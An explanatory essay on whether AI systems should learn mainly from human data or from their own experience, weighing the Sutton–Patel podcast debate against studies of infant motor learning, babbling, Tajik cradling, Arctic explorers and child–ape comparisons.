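# Human cultural learning as evidence on whether AI should learn from human data or from experience

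## How children became evidence in an argument about AI training

Cultural learning means gaining knowledge or skills from other people by watching them, listening to them or being taught by them. A child in Lisbon, for example, speaks Portuguese because the people around her speak it. Psychologists and anthropologists study cultural learning, but researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) also argue over it because they disagree about what an AI system should learn from. Both sides appeal to how people learn, though some hold that general intelligence has to come from a system's own trial and error, while others regard the huge stock of human writing as a sound foundation.

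The disagreement became public in *Richard Sutton*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast released on 26 September 2025. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, interviewed Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found the field of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. About thirteen minutes in, Patel remarked that kids start out by learning from imitation. "No, of course not," said Sutton. Patel, surprised, replied that babies try to make the sounds their mothers make and that older children copy the way their band hunts deer. Sutton asked how old these kids were and what Patel would say about the first six months.

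Patel had brought up children to defend large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn mostly from text that people wrote. He argued that people begin by copying others and only later learn by doing, so a machine that begins by copying people is starting the same way. Sutton rejected the premise that people begin by copying.

### The claim that human data is reaching its limit

Sutton had already put his positive case in writing that April with David Silver, his former PhD student and the head of reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind (The Decoder, *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*). In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that learning from human data is nearing its limit, and that future AI agents should learn mostly from experience, meaning data they generate by interacting with their environment.

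They have two limits in mind. One is supply: developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality material that could still improve a strong system. Silver and Sutton add that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", though they attach no measurement to this. (The International AI Safety Report 2026, as heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* summarises it, does find that improvements come increasingly from "post-training", the refinement of a model after its initial training. But post-training starts from a model that human text has already shaped, so the finding fits either camp.)

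The other limit is that even an endless supply of human data would not contain a theorem that nobody has proved. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent that learned to reason from the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago. It might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, while an agent that learned from those of 300 years ago might use Newton's terms. People got past each stage by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles, and Silver and Sutton think an agent must do the same or it will only echo what people already believe.

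Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trying out proofs in a system that checks them. The example can be used to stress experience, because it produced most of the proofs, or human data, because the program started from it.

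So the dispute is narrower than it looks. Patel told Sutton that people on his side also expect learning from experience to take up the overwhelming share of future computing. But they think a language model should be the starting point, because imitation gives it a good *prior*, meaning what a learner already believes or tends to do before new evidence arrives. A system with a decent prior gets some answers right from the outset and can learn from those successes. Sutton replied that a language model is the wrong place to start, a firmer position than that of the paper, which describes building on today's foundations.

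### Learning from text, from labels and from results

*Pretraining* is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of human writing. Given a sentence that begins "She cracked the walnut with a", the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If the next word in the actual text is "hammer", the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "hammer" a little more likely next time. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the text contains them. After training on trillions of pieces of text, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly.

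In *supervised learning*, a person supplies the answers. Someone labels a few thousand photographs "walnut" or "hazelnut", and the system learns to give the label the person would give. Developers do something similar after pretraining, when they train a model on questions with good answers written by experts. Researchers often call pretraining "self-supervised" to distinguish it from supervised learning, but the difference matters little in the argument with Sutton, because in both cases the learner has a target to match, and when the material is human writing, a person produced that target.

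*Reinforcement learning* has no such target. Put a robot arm in front of a walnut and give it one point whenever the kernel comes out whole. The arm tries things; whatever tends to earn points becomes more frequent. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write the general problem as the search for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

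J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here r is the reward for taking action a in situation s at time t, the sum runs over all time steps, and E means the average over possible outcomes. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a kernel three steps away is worth about 0.73 of a point now, and one ten steps away is worth about 0.35.

Dupoux and colleagues also give a formula for learning from observation, in which the learner minimises its average error over examples drawn from a given source. Nothing the learner does affects which example comes next. In reinforcement learning, each action changes the situation, so the learner's behaviour partly determines its data. Sutton used this contrast when Patel suggested that predicting text is a goal like any other, answering that tokens (the pieces of text) come at you and "if you predict them, you don't influence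 them".

Reinforcement learning can still involve people, though. Companies commonly train chatbots by having human raters judge the answers and using the judgements as reward. Silver and Sutton object to this practice because the raters judge an answer before seeing its consequences. Human feedback can also come after the consequences. An expert who approves a cake recipe on paper is prejudging it, but a person who eats the cake and says it was tasty gives what they call a *grounded* reward, one that measures a consequence. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton grant that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience.

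### One nut and several ways to open it

The dog shows how broadly the word "experience" can be used. Sutton defines it as the things that actually happen in your life, which include watching your aunt crack a nut. If that counts, then cultural learning is a kind of experience too, and there is nothing to argue about unless the terms are narrower.

Suppose a girl of four has a hard nut and no idea how to get into it. Left alone, she bites it, throws it at a tree, pounds it with a stone, and eventually notices that pounding works. That is *learning from experience*: she acts or observes for herself and registers what follows. (Researchers who model cultural evolution call it individual learning.)

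Now suppose that her aunt sits down beside her, stands a nut on its end in the hollow of a flat rock, and strikes the seam twice with a round stone. Anything the girl learns from this is cultural learning, also called social learning, but it can take different forms. If she stands her own nut on its end and strikes the seam twice, she is *imitating*, or reproducing the action. If she learns only that the nut can be opened and has food inside, she might open hers by stamping on it. Psychologists call this *emulation*, reproducing the result without the action. The aunt might also take the girl's hand and turn the nut the right way up, which is teaching. And if the aunt taps the stone on her knee before each blow, and the girl taps her own knee too, the girl is *overimitating*, or copying a step that visibly does nothing to open the nut.

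Dupoux and colleagues describe a toddler with a new toy, who may explore it at random, copy another child's goal or gesture, or follow an adult's instructions. They criticize current AI for confining these ways of learning to separate stages, in an order that engineers fix in advance, whereas a child switches between them depending on the situation.

The last term, *cumulative culture*, describes how a skill changes over many lifetimes. The aunt's grandmother used any rock that came to hand. Later, someone noticed that a hollow in the rock keeps the nut from rolling away, and someone else discovered that a bitter kind of nut becomes edible after a week in running water. Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond social learning*, define cumulative culture as the repeated modification and social learning of traits over successive generations. The argument about AI depends on a stronger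 definition, knowledge built up over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. The hollow rock hardly meets that standard, but soaking might, once it involves so many steps that nobody would discover them all by chance.

The word "cultural" describes where information comes from and need not imply any special machinery in the learner. Bumblebees copy the foraging preferences of other bees in the hive, and Singh and colleagues review experiments which suggest that the bees do this by plain association, as Pavlov's dog learned to associate a metronome with food. Inexperienced bees do not yet treat other bees as a sign of reward, and bees whose companions were paired with a bitter taste learned to avoid those companions. So a finding that children learn from others would not, by itself, show that they have a separate faculty for it.

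The distinction between watching and doing is also easy to confuse with the distinction between learning from people and learning from the world. A baby who watches a ball roll off a table is learning by observation, but from the ball rather than from a person. When a novice strikes a nut while her aunt corrects her grip, she is learning from a person through her own actions. Pretraining is both observational and dependent on people, which is one reason its critics sometimes seem to be attacking both features at once.

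### What the human case could show

People draw at least three inferences from human learning to machine learning, often in the same breath, and they need different evidence.

The most modest inference is that a route to intelligence can work because humans took it and became intelligent. Patel's side can say this of inherited knowledge, and Sutton's side can say it of animals that learn throughout life with no separate training phase. The inference holds only if humans really took the route, and if whatever else helped them succeed is either present in the machine or unnecessary. A child who copies her aunt, for example, already has hunger, hands and an evolved interest in her relatives. Patel concedes in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, an essay he published a few days later, that evolution first made an agent with goals, which can then imitate selectively, while AI developers first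 make an imitator and add the goals afterwards.

An inference to necessity is much stronger, because it concludes that machines cannot manage without something from the fact that humans could not. In the interview Patel argued that nobody could reason out from scratch how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, so learners have to begin by copying their elders. To apply this to AI, one has to show that people without inherited knowledge do fail, and that they fail for a reason that also applies to machines. The reason might apply only to humans. Sutton pointed out that every child has to learn about the world anew, whereas a digital system could do it once and its copies could start from what it had learned. He thought this would matter much more than learning from people. The same caution applies to Sutton's side. Infants may have no way to gain control of their arms except by moving them, but it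 does not follow that a system without arms has to learn mathematics that way.

Another argument relies on resemblance, as when Patel asked Sutton what school was, if not training data. The success of a human method is some reason to expect a similar machine method to work, provided the two are alike in the respects that make the human method work. Calling both "imitation" does not establish that. Patel acknowledges the differences in his essay. He writes that people do not learn from their elders by predicting the next word, and that they do not go around collecting a well-defined numerical reward either. He suggests that supervised learning may be related to human cultural learning roughly as planes are to birds.

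The comparison with planes also limits what Sutton can conclude from the opposite claim, that supervised learning does not occur in nature. Birds fly by flapping their wings, but planes don't. A method's lack of resemblance to nature counts against it only if the missing feature is one that every intelligent system needs, so Sutton would have to show that the feature is necessary.

### Babies and seal hunters

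For much of the exchange, the two men were explaining different things. Sutton was thinking of infants learning to control their bodies, waving their hands and moving their eyes, with no example to show them which muscle to tense. Patel was thinking of adult competence, and his examples were hunting seals, flying to the moon and making semiconductors. In the forum thread *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, one reader complained that the pair had talked past each other for this reason, and that Sutton made clear only late in the conversation that infants were his model of intelligence.

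The two claims hardly conflict as accounts of human development. A baby could learn to close her fist by trial and error and, fifteen years later, learn from her uncles how to bait a seal. Patel summarised the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's theory that people master such skills by copying what earlier generations worked out. Sutton replied that he thought about it the same way, but considered such copying "a small thing on top of" basic trial-and-error learning and prediction.

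Patel and Sutton mainly disagreed about whether to explain first what sets humans apart or what they share with other animals. Patel said that no animal can make a semiconductor, so anyone who wants to replicate intelligence should study what makes humans different. Sutton thought the opposite was obvious, and said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

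## The case that experience comes first, and how infants learn to move

Sutton's remark about squirrels rests on his account of how animals learn. He told Patel that they have two basic ways of learning. They learn to predict by noticing what tends to follow what, and they learn to control things by trying actions and seeing what happens. He did not count imitation as a basic process, though he allowed that people might imitate, or appear to, in "some extreme cases".

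This is too sweeping as an account of the psychology, since psychologists still dispute whether even newborns imitate. Sutton's better point is that an infant can't copy an action she can't perceive. A baby may want to make a sound she hears her mother make, but she can't hear what her mother's tongue, lips and breath are doing. She has a result to emulate and must find the action that produces it herself.

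Sutton claimed that normal life never supplies examples of what to do. When Patel offered school as a counterexample, Sutton took back the "never". But he thought nobody should base a theory of learning on school, because it comes late and only humans have it. He treated culture as a small addition for the same reason. Before our ancestors had language, they were animals and learned as animals do.

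### How a learner can do without a teacher

If nobody marks the baby's efforts, she needs some other way to tell the better ones from the worse. Sutton's answer is temporal difference learning, a method he helped to invent. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of how well things will go from situation s onwards, and after each step it calculates an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s′ is the new situation, and r and γ are the reward and the discount, as before. If δ is positive, things are going better than expected, so the learner raises its old estimate a little and becomes more likely to repeat what it just did.

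Sutton's example is chess. Suppose a player puts her chance of winning at 0.5, takes a piece, and then puts it at 0.7. She hasn't won anything yet, but the prediction error δ is 0.2 (with the discount factor γ at 1), and that rise reinforces the capture immediately. Sutton thinks the same process can sustain someone through ten years of building a company. The learner also uses everything else it senses to build a model of what its actions lead to, and it can check that model against what happens next.

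This is why Sutton rejects the idea that imitating text gives a machine a good prior. He argued that a prior is a first guess at the truth, so there has to be a truth to guess at. A reinforcement learner has one because the right action is the one that earns reward, and a system that predicts events has one because each event either happens or doesn't. But a language model in conversation has no goal, according to Sutton, so no response is the right one, and what it learned from text therefore can't be prior knowledge.

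Patel objected that next-word prediction already works by guessing and adjusting. Sutton replied that the next word is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. If a user answers in an unexpected way, the model doesn't change. Patel then pointed to the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and argued that they surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considered mathematics closer to planning, whereas in the physical world a learner has to find out what its actions do.

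That reply is a large concession. Once a developer sets a goal, there is a right answer, and the habits a model learned from text may or may not help the model reach it. We can't find out whether they do by defining "prior". Sutton's argument is stronger against a model that stops at pretraining and learns nothing lasting from its conversations.

He also has a reason unrelated to infants. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that use more computing power keep outperforming methods that build in human knowledge. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but that in practice it always has been. His explanation, which he called speculation, was that researchers grow attached to that approach.

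Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded on this idea. A person familiar with his thinking told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that the company would aim to build "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Kahn (2026) writes in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that the risk of human raters misjudging a good move leads purists such as Silver to conclude that a machine has to discard human knowledge to surpass it. That position goes further than Silver's 2025 paper with Sutton.

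In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, which Kahn describes in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026) as Europe's largest seed investment ever. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the idea is right. Sutton himself used the example of infants to support it.

### Learning to walk

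Walking suits his argument well. Adults can hold a baby's hands and cheer, but they can't tell her how to shift her weight.

In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012) measured how much practice infants get. Earlier researchers had mostly coaxed infants along a straight path in a laboratory. Adolph's team instead filmed 151 infants aged 11 to 19 months playing for an hour each, with a caregiver in the room, and counted steps and falls from the video. Infants of 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps, 17 falls and about 700 metres an hour, although they were moving for only a third of that time. Jarrett (2012), in *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?*, scales this up to six hours of activity and gets 14,000 steps and 100 falls a day. These figures are rough because they assume the rest of the day resembles an hour in a playroom with toys, stairs and a slide.

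A skilled crawler may start walking because everyone around her walks, but Adolph's team found another possible reason. Novice walkers went farther and faster than expert crawlers and, allowing for the time they spent moving, fell no more often. A baby who tried walking would therefore find that it worked better than crawling, which gives her a reason to continue that doesn't depend on copying anyone. The comparison doesn't rule out that seeing other people walk prompted her to try.

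The reward is harder to identify. Adolph told Popular Science that babies who set off from one point to another tend to veer away, or stop halfway to pick lint off the carpet, and that they are "not goal-directed the way researchers assume they are". This seems to be a problem for Sutton, who calls having a goal the essence of intelligence. He can reply that understanding one's surroundings better is itself rewarding, and he told Patel that an agent's reward should include something like this. But if any wandering can count as pursuing that reward, observing babies will never show that they lack a goal.

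Adolph also tested infants on slopes every week as they learned to walk. *Change in action* (2009) reports that infants who had just started walking went straight over the edge of impossibly steep slopes, and an experimenter had to catch them. Their judgement improved over several weeks of everyday walking, whether or not they had practised on slopes. Nobody had to give them a rule about gradients, because walking on ordinary floors taught them something about their own balance that they could apply to a slope. However, infants who have learned which slopes are too steep to crawl down have to learn again which are too steep to walk down.

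### Doing and watching

A study of free play can show how much infants practise, but testing whether they need that practice requires taking it away. Richard Held and Alan Hein did this with kittens in 1963. They raised the kittens in the dark and then placed them in pairs inside a drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness, while the other rode in a small gondola that moved whenever its partner did. Both saw much the same stripes go by, but only the walker controlled the movement. Afterwards, the walkers put out their paws when an experimenter lowered them towards a surface, and they avoided an apparent drop. The riders did neither, although they recovered soon after they could move freely in the light.

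This is good evidence that an animal learns to guide its movements by sight only if it moves itself. It is not evidence against learning from others, because the gondola kitten had only stripes to watch, not a skilled cat.

Psychologists can give babies a skill earlier than they would normally develop it. Amy Needham and her colleagues put Velcro mittens on three-month-olds, who can't yet grasp, and gave them toys that stuck to the mittens on contact, so a baby could pick up a toy by swatting at it. After two weeks of practicing for ten minutes a day, the babies made seven reaches in a four-minute test, compared with five for babies who had no training.

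van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, reviewed the 17 studies that followed. The most interesting of them concern what babies make of other people's reaches. In a typical test, a baby watches a hand reach for one of two toys, over and over, until she loses interest. The experimenter then swaps the toys' positions. If the hand now goes to the old place for a new toy, its path is familiar but its goal has changed, and a baby who looks longer at this has presumably been following the goal. Jessica Sommerville and her colleagues found that three-month-olds did so after 200 seconds with the mittens, while babies who took the test before wearing them did not. Later studies added babies who only watched someone else handle the toys, and found that watching did not have the same effect.

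Van den Berg and Gredebäck count six independent studies that found effects of this kind. This supports Sutton's view because it suggests that babies come to understand other people's actions by first learning to act themselves, and they need that understanding before they can copy intelligently. But the effect is narrow. In one experiment it disappeared when the test used different toys from the training. Another group found that babies with no mitten training could already tell an efficient reach from a roundabout one, though training made the effect larger.

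The original claim, that the mittens improve reaching itself, has less support. Van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022), in *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, randomly assigned 96 Swedish three-month-olds to two weeks with sticky mittens, two weeks of watching a parent move the toys, or no training. They published their main hypotheses and measures in advance and tracked the babies' fingers with motion sensors. Babies in every group reached more often at the end, and the mittens made no difference.

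That weakens the case for experience less than it seems to. The babies in the mitten group trained for about 90 minutes in total, whereas a new walker takes thousands of steps in that time. The mittens also do some of the grasping, since a baby wearing them never has to close her hand. *Assessing the Impact of Movement Consequences on the Development of Early Reaching* describes an earlier comparison in which babies who practiced for two weeks with non-sticky mittens also reached more, and were the only group to do significantly better than untrained babies. So practice may well be what helps, rather than the artificial success of picking up a toy that sticks to the mitten.

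### Babbling and who answers it

Patel cited speech as an example of early imitation, and Sutton cited it as a skill for which infants have no targets. Kimbrough Oller and Rebecca Eilers compared deaf and hearing infants closely in 1988 and found that hearing infants produced well-formed syllables, such as "ba" and "da", within their first ten months, while deaf infants did not. Psychologists had once thought that the two groups babbled alike, which would make babbling a product of growth rather than of anything the baby hears.

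So babbling depends on hearing, but that finding alone doesn't support either man's view. A deaf baby can't hear her mother's speech, which could serve as a model, or her own voice, which she needs to tell what her tongue has just done.

In 2008, Michael Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade came closer to separating these influences by studying babies of about nine and a half months who could all hear both. They asked some mothers to speak to their babies just after the baby babbled, and others to speak at times unrelated to the babbling. Babies whose mothers spoke just after they babbled began to use sound patterns from their mothers' speech in their own babbling. The other babies also heard speech but did not adopt its patterns.

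Hearing examples wasn't enough, so Sutton could fairly say that these babies learned by trial and error, from the consequences of their actions. But the consequence was another person's speech, which contained the pattern the babies took up. They copied the way their mothers put sounds together more than the particular sounds, so Patel could just as fairly call this imitation. Something similar may be true of reaching. Van den Berg and Gredebäck cite an experiment in which two-month-olds made more proper reaches when their mothers praised their first attempts.

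### Babies who spend the day in a cradle

If motor skill comes from practice, babies who get little practice should fall behind. Families in Tajikistan provide a natural test, because they traditionally keep infants in a wooden cradle called a gahvora. *The ties that bind* describes how the mother straightens the baby's arms and legs and binds them down, so that the baby can move only its head, and only slightly. She leans over the cradle to breastfeed, and a hole in the bottom makes nappies unnecessary. A baby may spend up to 20 hours a day like this.

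The psychologist Lana Karasik, with Adolph and others, has studied these children since 2014. The Association for Psychological Science (APS) summarises the findings in a teaching column, *Culture is Bound to Shape Motor Development*. About half of Tajik eight-month-olds could sit up alone, compared with 90 per cent in the World Health Organization's standard. Babies who spent more hours in the cradle also tended to crawl and walk later. By contrast, most five-month-olds in Kenya and Cameroon could already sit, well ahead of American and Italian babies, perhaps because mothers there set babies down without support.

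The evidence so far links more practice to earlier skill. But the Tajik children had all caught up by the age of four, despite having been heavily restricted as babies. This may be partly because they were less deprived of movement than their hours in the cradle suggest. At twelve months they spent as long in the cradle as American babies spent in high chairs, car seats and carriers, and they had about two hours more a day to move freely on the floor. Adolph also objects to treating one region's timetable as the norm. "Do you really want to say a third of the world is delayed", she asked in Science News' *Culture helps shape when babies learn to walk*.

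*Effects of Restrictive Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior & Expression of Affect* (2026), a preprint since published in a peer-reviewed version, describes an experiment on learning in 26 Tajik three-month-olds. Tajik babies of that age spend 18 to 22 hours a day in the cradle. A researcher laid each baby on a blanket and ran a ribbon from one ankle to a mobile overhead, so that kicking made the mobile move. Over a fifteen-minute session, the babies came to kick more with the tied leg than with the free one, and they kept kicking after the researcher disconnected the ribbon. The study had no comparison group of uncradled babies, but 80 to 90 per cent of North American three-month-olds also learn this in one session.

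A baby apparently doesn't need months of free movement before she can learn that her actions have effects, which supports Sutton's belief that this ability is basic. But his image of culture as something added on top doesn't describe these babies well. Adults in Tajikistan, Kenya and Cameroon don't tell a baby which muscles to tense, but from the first weeks of life their customs determine how much she moves, in what position, and who responds when she does.

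### From balance to toolmaking and mathematics

The studies of infants are good evidence for Sutton's claim that people learn to control their bodies mainly by using them. His argument extends to intelligence in general only if people learn toolmaking and mathematics in the same way, and those skills often lack the conditions that make walking learnable.

A toddler who leans too far finds out within a second, usually without hurting herself, and then tries again. Someone trying to discover the week-long soak that makes the bitter nut edible, testing one method a week, gets 52 results a year, which is fewer than a toddler's falls in a day. Temporal difference learning can help when success is far off, as in chess, but only if the learner can tell along the way that her position has improved, and a nut that has soaked for three days may taste as bitter as it did at the start.

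The infant studies also give little reason to expect that learning in one task will transfer to others. Balance learned on flat floors helps on slopes, but what a baby learns while crawling doesn't help her when she walks, and what babies learn with sticky mittens may not carry over to different toys. Sutton considers transfer an unsolved problem for machines as well. "We're not seeing transfer anywhere," he told Patel, adding that nothing in modern deep learning methods makes a system generalise well.

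In mathematics, a program that checks proofs can let a machine fail millions of times, quickly and harmlessly, so in that respect proving theorems is more like learning to walk than like discovering how to treat a nut. But this follows from how proof checkers work, and it would be true however babies learned to walk. Sutton separated mathematics from learning about the physical world when Patel brought up the Olympiad, so he can't easily use infants as evidence about both.

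Toolmaking combines the two kinds of learning. The girl with the nut has to practise her swing, because her aunt's arm is longer and stronger and nobody can describe to her exactly how hard to strike. But her aunt can tell her in a sentence whether to soak the nut first, and for how long.

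## The case that culture comes first, and the explorers who starved

The aunt's advice to soak the nut spares the girl a search that could take years. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) argues that people everywhere depend on advice like this, because nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. Henrich is the anthropologist whose theory Patel summarised to Sutton. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson have spent decades building mathematical models of how cultures evolve.

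Boyd and colleagues ask how humans came to live in so many habitats. The people who left Africa were tropical foragers, yet by 5,000 years ago humans lived in virtually every land habitat except Antarctica and some islands in Oceania. Local genetic change explains only a little of this. Many scientists credit our intelligence, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks people devise tools on the spot by reasoning about causes. Boyd and colleagues accept that the average human probably plans and reasons better than the average chimpanzee, but they don't think this is enough to explain how widely humans spread. If they are right, a forager would die without what other people have shown her, and culture is much more than the "small thing on top" that Sutton described.

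### How to catch a seal in January

Boyd and colleagues ask the reader to imagine being marooned on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November. Winter temperatures average between −25 °C and −35 °C. There are no plants to gather for most of the year, and the seals are under the ice.

The Netsilik and Copper Inuit, two Central Inuit groups, caught seals at their breathing holes. A seal claws several holes when the sea begins to freeze and keeps them open as the ice thickens. Hunters chose places where snow covered the ice, so that the seals wouldn't hear their footsteps, and worked in teams to watch as many holes as possible. A hunter broke the icy lid with the bone point at one end of his harpoon and sniffed the hole to check whether a seal still used it. He felt around inside with a long, curved piece of antler to learn the shape of the chamber and plan his thrust. Then he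 covered most of the hole with snow, tethered a bit of down over the gap, and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours. When the down moved, he struck with all his weight. The harpoon's head came off in the seal but stayed tied to a line of braided sinew, which he held until the animal tired and he could haul it out.

Nobody can stand still for hours at −30 °C in ordinary clothes. The best winter clothes were made of caribou skin from the autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, so a hunter who wanted a seal in January needed skins from caribou killed months before. Killing caribou took a powerful bow, and the Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler to make one from. They made it short, thin from front to back and wide near the centre, and they lashed a web of sinew to the back, the side that stretches when the archer draws. The seal provided meat, and its fat fuelled the stone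 lamp that melted ice for drinking water.

A made-up example shows why such a procedure is hard to discover alone. Suppose a hunter must get eight things right to catch a seal, and she has three plausible options for each. If she learns only whether she caught a seal, she has to guess the whole procedure at once, and a random guess has one chance in 6,561 of succeeding. If she could check each choice separately, as a toddler can check each step, she would need about 24 guesses.

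Real seal hunting falls between these extremes. A hunter who spears a seal and loses it has a fairly good idea of what to improve. She also doesn't have to rediscover the Inuit method, since any method that feeds her will do. Boyd and colleagues don't estimate how many other such methods there might be, but rely on what happened to people who had to find one.

### Franklin, Amundsen, and Burke and Wills

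In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, set out from Britain with two ships and 128 officers and men to find the Northwest Passage, the sea route around the top of North America. He had a large library and enough food for three years. According to *Franklin expedition lead exposure*, a 2018 study of the sailors' remains, ice trapped the ships off the northwest coast of King William Island in September 1846, and the 105 men still alive left the ships in April 1848. They headed south, hoping to reach a trading post on the mainland, but all of them died.

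The Netsilik had lived in the area for almost a thousand years. Their name for the island's main harbour, Uqsuqtuuq, means "lots of fat". Boyd and colleagues point out that the sailors had the same natural intelligence as the Netsilik and two years to work out how to feed themselves there, but did not manage it.

The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He sought out the Netsilik and learned from them how to catch seals, drive a dog sled and sew clothes out of skins. His expedition survived both winters and then completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

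Boyd and colleagues also briefly mention an Australian expedition whose story resembles that of the bitter nut. In August 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke and William John Wills left Melbourne to cross the continent from south to north. They and two companions nearly reached the north coast, but one companion died on the way back. In April 1861 Burke, Wills and the surviving companion, John King, reached their depot at Cooper Creek hours after the men waiting there had given up and left.

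The Yandruwandha, who lived along the creek, gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. But Burke distrusted them and drove them off with a gunshot. The three men then gathered nardoo and made the flour themselves, but they kept getting weaker even though they ate plenty of it. The likely reason is that nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and that the explorers, who could emulate the cakes but not imitate the cooking, left out steps the Yandruwandha used to make it safe. Burke and Wills died in the middle of winter. King found the Yandruwandha again, and they looked after him until a search party came in September.

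In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, a March 2025 interview, Henrich told Patel that the camels on one of these Australian expeditions escaped and did well. Central Australia still has wild camels. They can smell water a mile away, and their digestive system detoxifies what they eat, whereas people have come to rely on recipes for that. This complicates Sutton's advice to start by understanding a squirrel, because an animal that manages without culture may depend on its instincts and digestion as much as on anything it has learned.

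Isaac Strain, a lieutenant in the US Navy, had a similar experience in the rainforest. In 1854 he led a party into Darien, in what is now Panama, to look for a canal route. They got lost and ran out of food, and several died. The Guna people had long lived in the same region.

### Lead, scurvy and too little time

These expeditions are famous because they went wrong. Boyd and colleagues write that this "lost European explorer experiment" has been repeated many times, but they don't count the cases, so we can't tell how often stranded strangers fail. Alexander Selkirk, often taken as the model for Robinson Crusoe, survived alone on a Pacific island for more than four years. Four Russian walrus hunters are harder for the theory to explain. They lost their ship in Svalbard, in the high Arctic, in 1743, and had very little with them. They made spears and a bow out of driftwood, scrap iron and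 bear sinew, and lived largely on reindeer. Three were still alive when a ship found them six years later.

Defenders of the theory can fairly reply that none of these men lacked culture. Selkirk had a gun, a mild climate and the goats that earlier sailors had left behind. The Russians came from a community that hunted in the Arctic for a living, and they already knew what a bow was. But the same reply applies to Franklin's men, who had grown up in a culture suited to running warships, so their deaths are little evidence of how a person with no inherited knowledge would learn.

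They may also have been too ill to learn. Boyd and colleagues attribute the deaths to starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from tinned food. *Cannibalism*, a review for forensic specialists, adds botulism to the possible causes and describes cut marks on the bones that leave little doubt that the starving men ate their dead. Earlier tests found high levels of lead in the sailors' bones, hair and soft tissue, but according to *Franklin expedition lead exposure*, questions remain about when they absorbed it and how much it harmed them.

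Scurvy is weak support for the objection. It comes from a lack of vitamin C, which fresh seal meat supplies, so the men had scurvy partly because they couldn't hunt as the Netsilik did. Lead poisoning is stronger support, since local knowledge would not have cured it.

The comparison is weakest on time. The ice held the ships for about nineteen months before the crew left, and for most of that time the men had food on board and little reason to hunt seals through the ice. By the time they had to hunt, they were weak and on the move. They were also off the northwest coast, while the harbour named for its fat is in the southeast. There were 105 of them, in country where the Inuit lived in small groups. Amundsen had only six companions and plenty of supplies, so he could learn slowly.

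The defenders' best argument is that the Netsilik raised children in the region where the sailors died. The Netsilik were not naturally more intelligent than the British, so something else must explain the difference. Lead poisoning could explain why the sailors died, but not how the Netsilik survived. Boyd and colleagues also cite populations in Greenland and Tasmania that lost useful tools while living on land they knew well.

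King's survival is weaker evidence of cultural learning than it seems, because the Yandruwandha fed him and he could have survived without learning to get food himself. Amundsen's case is the only one of these in which outsiders clearly learned from the local people how to live there.

### Toddlers and apes

The explorers' fate may show that intelligence isn't enough, but it can't show that humans are unusually good at learning from one another. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested whether they are in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, by giving the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could talk but were years away from school. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better at everything. They should have done better on social tasks but about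 the same as the apes on physical ones if humans evolved particular skills for living in a culture.

The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward and comparing quantities. Children and chimpanzees both got 68 per cent of these right, and orangutans 59 per cent. In one test, 74 per cent of the chimpanzees managed to use a stick to get a reward that was out of reach, but only 23 per cent of the children did. On the social tasks, the children scored 74 per cent, the chimpanzees 36 and the orangutans 33.

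Much of that gap comes from one measure, a test with only three trials. The experimenter demonstrated the solution to a simple but not obvious problem, and the children then scored 86 per cent to the chimpanzees' 10. On the other two social measures, communication and understanding what others see and intend, the children's average lead over the chimpanzees is 20 percentage points, compared with 38 across all three.

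De Waal, Boesch, Horner and colleagues (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, objected that the tests disadvantaged the apes. The children sat with a parent, heard spoken instructions and dealt with a member of their own species, while the apes were alone and confined, and had to take their cues from a human. De Waal and colleagues added that apes learn readily from other apes, and that wild chimpanzees have traditions that differ from group to group.

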